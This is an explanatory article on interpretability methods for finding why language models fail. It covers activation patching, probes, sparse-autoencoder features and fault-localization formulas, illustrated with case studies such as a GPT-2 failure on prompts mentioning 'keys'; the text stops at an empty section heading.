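# Comparing a Model's Internals on Successes and Failures to Find Why It Fails

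## How successful and failed runs are compared

A neural network that answers one question correctly may get a nearly identical question wrong. Researchers can record every number the network computes for each answer, then compare the two records to look for the difference that caused the error. This method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. It resembles an older debugging method in which programmers compare the tests a program passes with the tests it fails.

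A run is one pass of a network over an input. It counts as successful or failed only by a stated standard, such as a reference answer, a unit test or a human judgement. A loose standard mislabels runs before the comparison starts.

### From tokens to a prediction

Most of the networks studied are language models, which produce text one token at a time. A token is a whole word or a fragment of one. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum" (*PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each block adds its output to the vector at each token position. This running vector is called the residual stream. An activation is any number or vector that the model computes along the way.

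Writing $H_k$ for the residual stream after block $k$, Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the update in two steps:

$$H'_k = H_{k-1} + \text{Attn}_k(H_{k-1}), \qquad H_k = H'_k + \text{MLP}_k(H'_k)$$

The first step, attention, is the only one that moves information between token positions. Each attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For a given position, each head computes a set of weights over the positions up to that point and brings in a weighted mixture of information from them. In "The Colosseum is in", a head can carry information about the landmark to the last word, where the model predicts what comes next.

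The second step, the feedforward layer (the MLP in the formula), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original size. The numbers between the two multiplications are the feedforward neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as there are dimensions in the residual stream.

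After the last block, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, the model picks a token, and the process repeats with that token appended. Since every head and feedforward layer contributes by addition, a researcher can measure how much any one of them added, or replace only its contribution.

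Single neurons make awkward units of analysis because the same neuron often fires for unrelated inputs. A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild an activation $h$ from a much larger set of features, only a few of them active at once:

$$\text{SAE}(h) = W^{\text{dec}}\,\phi(W^{\text{enc}}h + b^{\text{enc}}) + b^{\text{dec}} \approx h$$

The function $\phi$ sets most entries to zero, and each remaining entry is the strength of one feature. An automated procedure then labels each feature by summarizing the texts that activate it.

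Small changes in wording can change which features are active. Ladner and Althoff ran an adversarial test that swapped a single word for a synonym and compared the twenty most active features before and after. They measured overlap as the number of features that appeared in both sets divided by the number that appeared in at least one set. Averaged over layers, the overlap was 0.37 for a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and 0.78 for one on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Some of the change comes from the model itself, since GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction on 21% of such paraphrases. A feature that is active in a failed run and inactive in a successful one may therefore reflect a difference in wording unrelated to the failure.

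### What each design holds fixed

A successful run and a failed run usually differ in many ways that have nothing to do with the failure, so a comparison is more useful when it controls for more of those differences. Most studies use one of four designs.

The most controlled comparison starts from a prompt on which the model succeeds and changes one detail so that the model fails. The weights, the task and the rest of the wording stay the same, so the two prompts form a minimal pair. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) studies a well-known error, the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, by comparing a chat format that triggers it with a simple format that does not.

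This control also limits what the comparison can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Comparing them picks out the components that handle which leader it is, but not those that make the answer a country, because both runs use those in the same way. Such a comparison would miss a fault in any component that both runs use in the same way.

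Researchers can also compare successful and failed runs on the same prompt. Models usually choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same question asked ten times may get seven right answers and three wrong ones. Comparing those attempts holds the question and its difficulty fixed. However, in a standard language model each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so two samples from one prompt have identical activations up to the first token on which they differ. That first difference comes from random sampling, so the comparison can show how a run developed after an unlucky token, but it cannot reveal a difference in how the model processed the question, because there was none.

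A looser design is to gather hundreds or thousands of different prompts, sort them by whether the model succeeded or failed, and compare the two groups. Only the model and the general type of task stay fixed. This works even when researchers can't construct a minimal pair, and it averages out the quirks of individual prompts. But the prompts a model fails on also tend to be longer, rarer and above all harder, and difficulty alone can make the activations differ.

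Finally, researchers can compare parts of a single long run. If a model first goes wrong at the sixth step of a calculation, they can treat the steps before it as a success and the steps after it as a failure. Both parts come from the same prompt and attempt, but later tokens follow more text, and everything after the error also has the error in its context. Researchers therefore need error-free runs of similar length to separate the effect of the mistake from the effect of position. Someone also has to mark where the first error occurs.

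### Measuring the difference

Suppose a researcher has recorded the activation $h$ at one layer and one token position in $n_F$ failed runs and $n_S$ successful ones. The simplest summary is the difference-of-means direction:

$$d = \frac{1}{n_F}\sum_{i \in \text{failed}} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i \in \text{successful}} h_i$$

The dot product $d \cdot h$ then scores any new run, and a higher score means the run looks more like the failures.

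A linear probe is a small classifier that fits its own direction $w$ and offset $b$ to the labelled runs:

$$p(\text{failure} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Unlike $d$, the fitted $w$ can account for how the dimensions vary together, but it can also overfit. With 4,000 numbers per activation and only a few hundred runs, a linear probe can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Only its performance on runs it was not trained on is evidence that it has found a real difference between successes and failures.

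The usual measure of that performance is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_F > s_S) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_F = s_S)$$

If three failures score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two successes score 0.5 and 0.2, the failure scores higher in five of the six failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Because AUROC does not depend on how common failures are, it helps when comparing studies, but a probe with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms where failures are rare.

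A high probe score shows that the activations contain information about the outcome. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out that such a score does not show that the model uses this information to make its prediction.

The logit lens comes closer to the output. It takes the residual stream after an intermediate layer $\ell$ and decodes it as though the model had stopped there:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(\text{LN}(h_\ell)\,W_U)$$

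LN stands for layer normalization, a rescaling that the model applies before its real output. If the right answer ranks first at layer 20 but has dropped out of the top predictions by layer 30, the layers in between are worth examining. Direct logit attribution, a companion technique in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), applies the unembedding matrix to what a single layer or head has added, to estimate how much that part contributed to the logit of the right or wrong token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes that the lens gives no plausible predictions in some models, and describes variants that first learn a translation from each layer to the output. When the lens does not show the right answer, the answer may still be there in a form that $W_U$ cannot decode.

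### Changing a run to test the difference

The methods described so far observe a run without changing it. To find out whether an internal difference affects the output, a researcher has to change that difference and check the result.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero or with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. Steering adds a direction $d$ to the activation $h$, giving $h + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and a negative value pushes the activation away from the failures. Both methods are imprecise. For example, an activation in "The Colosseum is in" also encodes that the text is English and that it is a statement about a place, and ablating the activation disturbs all of this information.

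Activation patching is more selective because the replacement comes from a matched run. The basic procedure, with a successful and a failed prompt of equal token length, goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the successful prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the failed prompt and record the output.
3. Run the failed prompt again, but overwrite one activation, say the output of one attention head at one position, with the saved value. Let the rest of the computation continue from there.
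4. Compare the new output with the old one, then repeat for every component of interest.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call these the clean, corrupted and patched runs. To measure the effect they use the logit difference, $LD$, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, and report the share of the gap that the patch recovers:

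$$R = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{failed}}}{LD_{\text{successful}} - LD_{\text{failed}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is −1 in the failed run, +3 in the successful run and +1 after the patch. Then $R = (1 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5$, so the patch recovers half the gap. The right answer now has a higher logit than the wrong one, so counting only correct answers would make the patch look like a complete fix. It would also miss the effect of a patch that moved the difference from −1 to −0.1. This is the main reason to prefer a continuous measure when searching through many components.

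The logit difference can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that only damages the model will often appear to help, because a failed run starts with a strong preference for the wrong answer and any damage weakens it. In the example above, a patch that removed all preference between the two answers would bring the difference to 0 and score 0.25 without restoring anything. Researchers can catch this by checking each answer's logit separately to see whether the right one rose.

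The direction of copying also matters. Copying an activation from the successful run into the failed one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the success depended on it. Suppose a model needs both part A and part B to get the answer. Restoring A alone in the failed run does nothing, because B is still wrong, but breaking A alone in the successful run ruins the answer. If either part is enough by itself, restoring A fixes the failed run, and breaking A in the successful run does nothing because B still works. Real models have something like this second case in backup heads, which become active when another head stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A component that shows no effect in one direction may therefore still matter a good deal. Zhang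 and Nanda found that the list of important components also changes with how the failing prompt is built and which metric is used.

### Forerunners in software debugging

Programmers swapped states between passing and failing runs before researchers did so with transformers. In *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, Zeller (2002) studied a crash in the GNU C compiler. An automatic procedure repeatedly cut down the crashing input and, after 21 tests and about two seconds, isolated the characters "+1.0". This gave a minimal pair of inputs, one that crashed the compiler and one that lacked only those characters and did not. Zeller then proposed pausing both runs at the same point, copying the values of some variables from the failing run into the passing one, and letting the passing run continue. If it then crashed, those values were part of the cause.

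This is essentially activation patching, and it ran into the same problem. Copying a memory address from one run into the other would crash the compiler immediately, because the address had no meaning there. Such a crash gives no information about the original bug, so Zeller counted only crashes at the same location as the original one. Cleve and Zeller's *Locating Causes of Program Failures* extended the search from program state to time, looking for the moments when a new variable becomes a cause of the failure. The before-and-after design for long runs has a similar aim.

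A separate tradition relied on counting. Jones, Harrold and Stasko, in *Visualization of Test Information to Assist Fault Localization*, coloured each statement of a program according to how the passed and failed tests used it. The technique became known as Tarantula, and Jones and Harrold (2005), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, turned the colours into a ranking by suspiciousness:

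$$\text{suspiciousness}(e) = \frac{\text{failed}(e)/\text{total failed}}{\text{failed}(e)/\text{total failed} + \text{passed}(e)/\text{total passed}}$$

One example is a short program that should return the middle of three numbers but has one wrong line. One of its six tests fails. The failing test and one of the five passing tests execute the wrong line, which gives that line a score of $1/(1 + 0.2)$, or 0.83, the highest in the program. A stricter method that ruled out every line executed by any passing test would have ruled out the wrong line.

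The formula applies directly to a network. If a unit is active in 40 of 50 failed runs and 10 of 100 successful ones, the proportions are 0.8 and 0.1, and the score is $0.8/(0.8 + 0.1)$, about 0.89. A unit active in every run scores 0.5. The formula handles rare events poorly, because a unit active in a single failed run and no successful ones scores a perfect 1. Ochiai, another formula from the same field, divides the number of failed runs with the unit active by the square root of (all failed runs × all runs with the unit active). It ranks the two units more sensibly, giving the first unit 0.80 and the rare one 0.14.

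In software, a statement either executes or does not, so passing and failing tests can be compared by which statements they execute. *SemLoc* (2026) observes that this comparison works poorly when the tests execute the same statements and differ only in the values computed. This is the normal situation in a standard neural network, because every neuron produces some value on every run.

Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, solved this problem by calling a neuron active when its output exceeded a threshold. They counted each neuron's activity on correctly and incorrectly classified images, then ranked the neurons with Tarantula, Ochiai and a third formula, D\*. To test the ranking, they slightly altered images that the network had classified correctly, to increase the output of the most suspicious neurons. In one small network for handwritten digits, accuracy on the altered images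 fell to between 20% and 23% when they targeted the ten top-ranked neurons, compared with 75% for neurons picked at random. On colour photographs, Tarantula again beat random choice, but D\* did not.

So increasing these neurons' activity causes errors. But the experiment created new failures and repaired none of the old ones, so it doesn't show whether these neurons caused the errors used to score them. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) raised two other objections in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*: the activity threshold is arbitrary, and scoring neurons one at a time misses faults that spread along chains of neurons.

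Later work in this line attempted repairs. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) scored the feedforward neurons of an image transformer by how strongly they fired on misclassified images and how much their variation differed between correctly and incorrectly classified ones. It combined these scores with measures of each weight's influence, then searched for better values for the most suspicious weights. The average repair rate across 18 sets of errors was 74.7%, against 17.1% for an earlier method. This is much better evidence that the selected weights matter, though a change in one place can also compensate for a fault in another.

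### Predicting, locating and explaining a failure

Studies of failed runs make claims of three different strengths, and the weakest is that the failure can be predicted. *VoxelSBFL* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated robot arm without any access to the network controlling it. The method divides the space around the arm into small cubes and applies 34 Tarantula-style formulas to 96,000 attempts at picking up objects, to find which cubes the arm passed through when it failed. The best formulas reached an AUROC of 0.704 on new attempts. The map of suspicious cubes is useful for deciding which recordings to inspect, but the arm may enter a bad region because the attempt has already gone wrong. Similarly, a probe that detects failure from activations may be detecting a consequence of the failure rather than its cause.

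Researchers need to intervene on a part of the model to show that it is responsible for the failures. Changing that part should change the outcome of failed runs, and do so more than a comparable change elsewhere. The effect should also hold on runs that weren't used to find the part. Even then, the result may not hold for other inputs, because a head that matters for one kind of prompt may not matter for another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes patching, ablation and steering as tests of necessity, sufficiency or causal relevance on a specified distribution of inputs.

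An explanation must also cover what the part computes, from which inputs, and why the result is wrong in one case and right in another. For example, Llama-3.1-8B can wrongly judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.8. An interactive tool for inspecting the model revealed that neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses fired on the token sequence "9.11". *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* found most of the neurons it examined more active in the failing chat format than in the simple format, although one in layer 14 was about equally active in both. One possible explanation is that the model treats the numbers as dates or verses, in which case 9.11 comes after 9.8. Higher activity during failures is only enough to predict them. If silencing the neurons produced the right answer, that would locate at least part of the problem. The date-and-verse explanation would need further tests,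 because it implies that the model should also make mistakes on other decimals that look like verses and do better on decimals that resemble neither dates nor verses.

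## A small model that fails when the sentence mentions keys

The date and Bible-verse neurons are a tempting explanation for the error in the 9.11 example because their labels fit it so well. Researchers found a feature with an equally suggestive label in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, and in this case they tested it.

The task was indirect object identification. If a text begins "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the name of the person who receives the drink. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this ability in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that information to turn attention away from "John", and the name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

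Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, examined the cases where the model gets this wrong. They generated 300 prompts at random from 29 names, eight places, eight objects and four sentence templates. They counted a run as successful only if the model's first word was the right name. The model succeeded on 239 prompts and failed on 61.

For each prompt, they recorded the residual stream entering layer 8 of 12 and decomposed it into 24,576 features with a published sparse autoencoder. They averaged each feature's activation over the prompt's last three tokens, so each prompt had one number per feature. The whole run took about ten minutes on a laptop.

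### Ranking 24,576 features

Moghadasi and Ghaderi then compared each feature's average strength in failed runs, $\bar a_F$, with its average in successful runs, $\bar a_S$. They used two measures, Welch's $t$ and Cohen's $d$:

$$t = \frac{\bar a_F - \bar a_S}{\sqrt{s_F^2/n_F + s_S^2/n_S}}, \qquad d = \frac{\bar a_F - \bar a_S}{\sqrt{\dfrac{(n_F-1)s_F^2 + (n_S-1)s_S^2}{n_F+n_S-2}}}$$

Here $s_F$ and $s_S$ are the standard deviations within the two groups, and $n_F$ and $n_S$ are the numbers of runs. Welch's $t$ grows with the number of runs, and it gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the feature had no real connection with failure. Cohen's $d$ measures the difference in units of standard deviation, regardless of the number of runs. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

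With 24,576 features tested, about 1,200 would reach p < 0.05 by chance even if none of them had anything to do with failure. The Holm correction addresses this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/24,576, or about 0.000002, the next below 0.05/24,575, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Only the features before that point count as significant, which keeps the probability of any false positive at 5% or less. Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose this strict rule because they planned to read the label of every significant feature by hand.

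After the correction, 146 features were significant, and 105 features had an absolute $d$ above 0.8. Feature 17,491 ranked first, with $d = 2.93$. Its average strength was 10.28 in failed runs and 0.18 in successful ones. Its automatically generated label on Neuronpedia, an online feature catalogue, is about cryptographic keys.

One of the eight objects in the prompts was "the keys". The feature barely activated on any prompt without that phrase. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with the phrase (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%).

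We can calculate from these counts how well the word alone separates failures from successes, using a variable that is 1 if the prompt contains "keys" and 0 otherwise. The variable is 1 in 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes, which gives it a $d$ of 2.91 and an AUROC of 0.84. Feature 17,491 has a $d$ of 2.93 and an AUROC of 0.839, so it predicts failure almost exactly as well as searching the prompt for "keys" does.

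The Holm correction does not prevent this, because it corrects for differences that arise by chance, and this difference is real. Averaging over the last three tokens also made the difference easy to find. In a prompt that ends "gave the keys to", those tokens are "the keys to", so a third of the measurement comes from the object word itself.

### What counted as a failure

Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their 79.7% accuracy as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported. But Wang and colleagues found that the model preferred the right name to the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. The figures differ at least partly because Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, whereas Moghadasi and Ghaderi also counted any other first word, such as "the" or "her", as a failure.

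Such words are often close competitors. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) lists the model's top predictions for the ten cases in which the published circuit of 26 heads differed most from the full model. The model ranked the right name first on all six of the different prompts in the list, and on five the runner-up was "the" or "her", ahead of the other name.

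This suggests that the model may simply write "the" after "John gave the keys to", because "the keys to the house" is an ordinary English phrase. The audit would count that as a failure even if nothing were wrong with how the model chooses between Mary and John. Moghadasi and Ghaderi at first assumed that the model was predicting the wrong name. Their paper does not break the 42 failures down by what the model wrote, but they released the predictions, so this would be quick to check. That check should come before any search for a mechanism, because a preference for "the" and a preference for "John" would need different explanations.

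Another result fits the dull explanation, but only loosely. Feature 10,036, labeled as granting or offering something to others, was stronger in successful runs ($d = -1.01$). It responds most to words such as "to" and "unto". If the model treats the "to" after "keys" as part of "the keys to the house", a feature for giving things to people should be weaker there.

The effect is also weaker evidence about the standard benchmark than the audit implies. Moghadasi and Ghaderi write that their eight objects come from the original item lists. But the templates of Wang and colleagues introduce the object with "a", which doesn't fit "keys", and "keys" isn't among the eight objects that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list for a widely used version of the dataset (ring, kiss, bone, basketball, computer, necklace, drink and snack).

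### Three controls

Moghadasi and Ghaderi first hypothesized that the word "keys" activates a cryptography feature, which then interferes with choosing the name. They tested this in three ways.

The most direct test was ablation. They subtracted the feature's contribution from the residual stream at every token of the 45 keys prompts and had the model answer again. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy should have risen towards its level on the other prompts. Instead, it fell from three correct answers (6.7%) to two (4.4%). Accuracy on the other 255 prompts did not change.

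This rules out the simplest explanation, that the failures depend on this one feature at layer 8. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that the feature is not a sufficient cause, but removing a feature tests whether it is necessary for the failure. To test sufficiency, they needed to add the feature to prompts that normally succeed. They also counted only right and wrong answers, so the ablation may have changed the logits without changing the first word. Munigety (2026) saw something similar on the same model and task in *From Correlation to Cause*. Removing a feature that responded to one particular name lowered the logit difference by 0.7, yet the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly with fifteen such features removed at once.

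For the second control, a comparison with the raw activations, Moghadasi and Ghaderi trained linear probes to predict failure from different inputs and scored them on held-out prompts. The table adds the word-only variable.

| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whether the prompt contains "keys" (calculated from the counts) | 0.84 |
| Top feature | 0.839 |
| Top 10 features | 0.837 |
| Top 20 features | 0.872 |
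| Top 50 features | 0.920 |
| Top 100 features | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| Raw residual stream (768 numbers) | 0.929 |

The raw residual stream predicts failure as well as the top 100 features, so the autoencoder made part of the signal easier to name but uncovered nothing about failure that was otherwise hard to read. The top ten features together do no better than the first one alone, presumably because they all track the same word. The comparison doesn't show what raises the score from 0.84 to 0.93. Failure rates on the other seven objects ranged from 0% to 16.2%, so the choice of object may again explain some of the increase. A classifier given only the object's name would have been a useful addition to the comparison.

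For the third control, they repeated the audit with five random seeds. Each seed gave a new set of 300 prompts for the same model and autoencoder. The failure rate on keys prompts ranged from 75.0% to 93.3%, with a mean of 85.2%, so the behaviour is not a fluke of one sample, although the original run was at the top of that range. Feature 17,491 ranked first only in the original run. Feature 7,536 ranked first in two of the others, and features 10,960 and 19,149 in one each.

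The changes in which feature ranks first reflect small differences in $d$. In the original run, those three features had $d$ values of 2.90, 2.78 and 2.89, and the top feature had 2.93. When several features follow the same word almost equally well, small changes in the sample determine which ranks first. The seed check therefore rules out any special role for feature 17,491 and any explanation based on its label, but it does not show that the group of features is noise.

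### Failures without keys

Moghadasi and Ghaderi also repeated the analysis on the 255 prompts that did not mention keys. Only 5 features were significant, compared with 146 before, and the largest $d$ was about 1.40.

The other 141 features were not necessarily all keys detectors. This analysis had only 19 failures, so a feature needed a much larger difference to pass the Holm correction. Thirty-one features still had $|d| > 0.8$. But the ranking from the full set of prompts doesn't help identify what causes the remaining failures, because one phrase dominated that ranking.

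### What the ablation leaves open

Moghadasi and Ghaderi list three explanations that their ablation cannot rule out. Feature 17,491, at layer 8, may be a trace of the word "keys" that plays no part in the failure. The cause may be distributed over several features, so that removing one makes no difference. Or the damage may happen before layer 8. The first and third explanations could both be true.

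The earlier layers may matter. Neuronpedia lists a feature for encryption keys at layer 4. Two of the four S-inhibition heads are in layer 7, and the heads that detect the repeated name are earlier still. An ablation at the input to layer 8 takes effect only after all of these have been computed.

Activation patching on minimal pairs could distinguish between the explanations. A researcher would take a prompt that the model completes correctly with "the gift" but not with "the keys", then copy the whole residual-stream vector from the successful run into the failed one, at one layer and one position at a time. After each copy, they would record the logits for "Mary", "John" and "the".

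Copying the vector for the object word before the first layer must repair the failure, because it amounts to changing the word. The researcher needs to find out how many layers later the copy still works. If it stops working before layer 8, while copying the vector at the final "to" starts to work, then the influence of "keys" has already reached the position where the model produces its answer, and removing a feature from the word itself at layer 8 is too late to repair the failure. If copying the object word's vector at layer 8 still works, the cause is still in that vector, but it is not feature 17,491 alone. The researcher could then copy larger and larger groups of features to see how many are needed to repair the failure. Adding feature 17,491 to the "gift" prompts would show whether it can cause a failure at all.

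None of this takes much compute. Munigety reports such a sweep over all 12 layers and 15 token positions, using 30 pairs of prompts that differed in their names. All the experiments in that paper together took about twenty minutes without a graphics processor. The same sweep with objects swapped instead of names would answer most of the question.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) did something similar for other objects in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. They counted an error only when the model preferred the wrong name to the right one, which happened on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The published circuit of 26 heads reproduced few of these errors, so they searched for heads whose output at particular positions would bring the errors back. Their enlarged circuit reproduced 137 additional errors on new prompts.

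They then changed the object in those 137 prompts to "snack", so that "gave a bone to" became "gave a snack to", for example. From these runs they copied only what the added heads read from the object word. This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. When they also held the output of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of the 107 repairs disappeared. An object word can therefore change which name the model predicts, largely by disturbing the heads meant to suppress the subject. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment in the enlarged circuit rather than the full model, and they could not tell which property of the object was responsible. The result still supports a cause spread over several heads, some of them before layer 8. "Keys" could work in the same way only if it produces wrong names in the first place.

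### How a word can look like a mechanism

The generator chose objects at random, so the link between "the keys" and failure is causal. Putting the phrase into a prompt makes the model fail, but the audit could not show how. Any feature that detects the word will also correlate with failure, whether or not the model uses that feature to choose its answer. A label such as "cryptographic keys" makes this correlation look like a mechanism. The labels are also imprecise. For a similar feature at layer 11, Neuronpedia shows one automatic description about encryption and electronic keys, and another about keys "in various contexts".

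The same thing happens in larger studies. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used Cohen's $d$ to pick the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from other text, in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the words that strongly activate each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the supposed reasoning features, depending on the combination. For the remaining features they analysed, a language model wrote counterexamples, including text without reasoning that still activated them, and none of the features passed all the tests. A similar check on feature 17,491 would put "keys" into sentences in which nobody gives anything to anyone. If the feature is just as strong there, it detects the word, and its label is no evidence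 about why the model failed to name Mary.

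## Prompts that work and rewordings that fail

Replacing "the gift" with "the keys" changes what a sentence is about as well as whether the model completes it correctly. The comparison is cleaner when both prompts ask for the same thing but only one works. Such pairs are easy to find. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B for the opposites of the same words in several ways. Its accuracy varied by up to a factor of four, depending on the wording and the number of examples in the prompt. The model can do the task, so something must go wrong in how it processes the weaker prompts.

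### Heads that name the task

Yang and colleagues compared prompts that state the task, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with prompts that only give examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". They applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head. Some outputs decoded to the answer, "Tokyo", and others to a description of the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the output of head 25 in layer 16 decoded to "cities" on both prompts, and to "companies" when the prompt was about who makes a product.

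They named the heads that describe the task lexical task heads, and the heads that decode to the answer retrieval heads. To find the lexical task heads for 17 simple tasks, they wrote a list of words describing each task. A head counted as a lexical task head for a prompt if at least one of its ten highest-ranked tokens was on the list, and for a style of prompt if this happened on at least 10% of the prompts in that style. Among prompts that the model answered correctly, the two styles shared an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads.

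To test whether these heads carry information about the task, Yang and colleagues gave the model only "Japan:", with no indication of the task. They then replaced the heads' outputs with their averages over many capital-city prompts, multiplied by a scaling factor. Averaging removes most of what is specific to one country and keeps what the prompts have in common. The patch recovered 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect.

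Prompts that the model answered correctly activated more lexical task heads than prompts it answered incorrectly, and the output vectors of these heads were longer on average. Adding examples to a prompt also increased both measures, and in 14 of the 17 tasks at least one of them rose with accuracy. The difference in number is the weaker result because Yang and colleagues selected the heads on prompts with correct answers, which could by itself make the heads look more common in successes.

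They then intervened on the failures, replacing the heads' outputs with scaled-up averages from correct prompts. This fixed some of the failures, and it also led more retrieval heads to decode to the right answer and each to add more to that answer's logit. The change in the retrieval heads matters because accuracy on a set of failures starts at zero, so any disturbance that changes the answers can only raise it. Merely scrambling the output would be unlikely to make the retrieval heads work better.

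Even so, a stronger task signal than normal may compensate for a fault elsewhere. The repair shows that strengthening the signal is enough for the model to succeed on some prompts, but not that a weak signal caused it to fail on them. The scaling also has limits. When Yang and colleagues strengthened the heads for Python on a JavaScript prompt, a moderate factor made the model write Python 90% of the time, but a larger one made it repeat the word "Python".

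Some prompts seem to fail because they activate a competing task, though the evidence for this is correlational. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of the intended "Dodge", the car's maker. The missile example fits both "who made it" and "which country is it from". Prompts containing it activated fewer heads for the producer task, and activated the heads for the country task more strongly, than prompts with unambiguous examples such as "Gmail: Google".

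### Assembling a word from its pieces

Two prompts can differ even less, with the same letters split into different tokens. Most common English words have their own token, but a researcher can give the model the pieces instead, such as "ta" and "ble" for "table". The model then has to put the word together internally. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied when the model succeeds at this, using Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model with 32 layers.

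They needed a standard of success, so they compared each split word with the same word as a single token. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the two residual streams at layer 30, taken at the last piece of the split word:

$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\!\left(h^{(30)}_{\text{split}},\; h^{(30)}_{\text{whole}}\right)$$

A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. For the 20% of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest 20%. For instance, "ad" plus "vanced" works well, but after "advance" plus "d" the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

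Busigin and Pinter then built pairs of one success and one failure that shared a piece. In 6,409 pairs, the shared piece came last, as in "po|or" (canonicity 0.91) and "err|or" (0.48). The final position starts out identical in both, so any difference there must arrive through attention. In another 6,254 pairs, the shared piece came first, as in "fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51). Attention then has nearly the same information to draw on, so the difference must come from how the model processes the last piece.

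For each pair, they copied one component's output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one. They measured how far the patched run moved towards the successful word, as a share of the gap between the two runs. The results separate two stages, both in layer 1, which is the second layer because they count from zero:

| Patched output in layer 1 | Last piece shared | First piece shared |
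|---|---|---|
| Attention | 53% of the gap | 1% of the gap |
| Feedforward layer | smaller than attention's effect | 53% of the gap |

Attention brings information about the first piece to the last position, and the feedforward layer combines it with the piece already there. Three attention heads account for most of attention's contribution, and together they closed 39% of the gap.

Several controls support this account. Patches before layer 1 had no effect when the pair shared its last piece, as expected if no information has yet arrived from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter also patched in the same activations from unrelated words and checked the next-token predictions. The matched attention patch closed 42% of the gap in top predictions, against 1% for the unrelated word. The matched feedforward patch closed 40%, against 2%. Attention in layer 1 has a similar but much weaker effect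 between ordinary words. Patching between "the cat" and "a cat" closed 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure.

However, the patch does not repair the failed word. Copying attention's output from "po|or" into "err|or" makes the model represent "poor", not "error". The experiment therefore shows where the model assembles words, but not why it assembles some of them badly. It does rule out the explanation that attention sends a general signal that assembly has succeeded, because attention's output is nearly the same for "folder" and "food", although the model assembles only one of them successfully.

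The two stages appeared in all twelve models tested, at depths that varied with how the model encodes token positions. Models with rotary encoding, which gives attention access to relative positions, needed one to five layers to close 80% of the gap. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed five to ten.

### Choices that change the result

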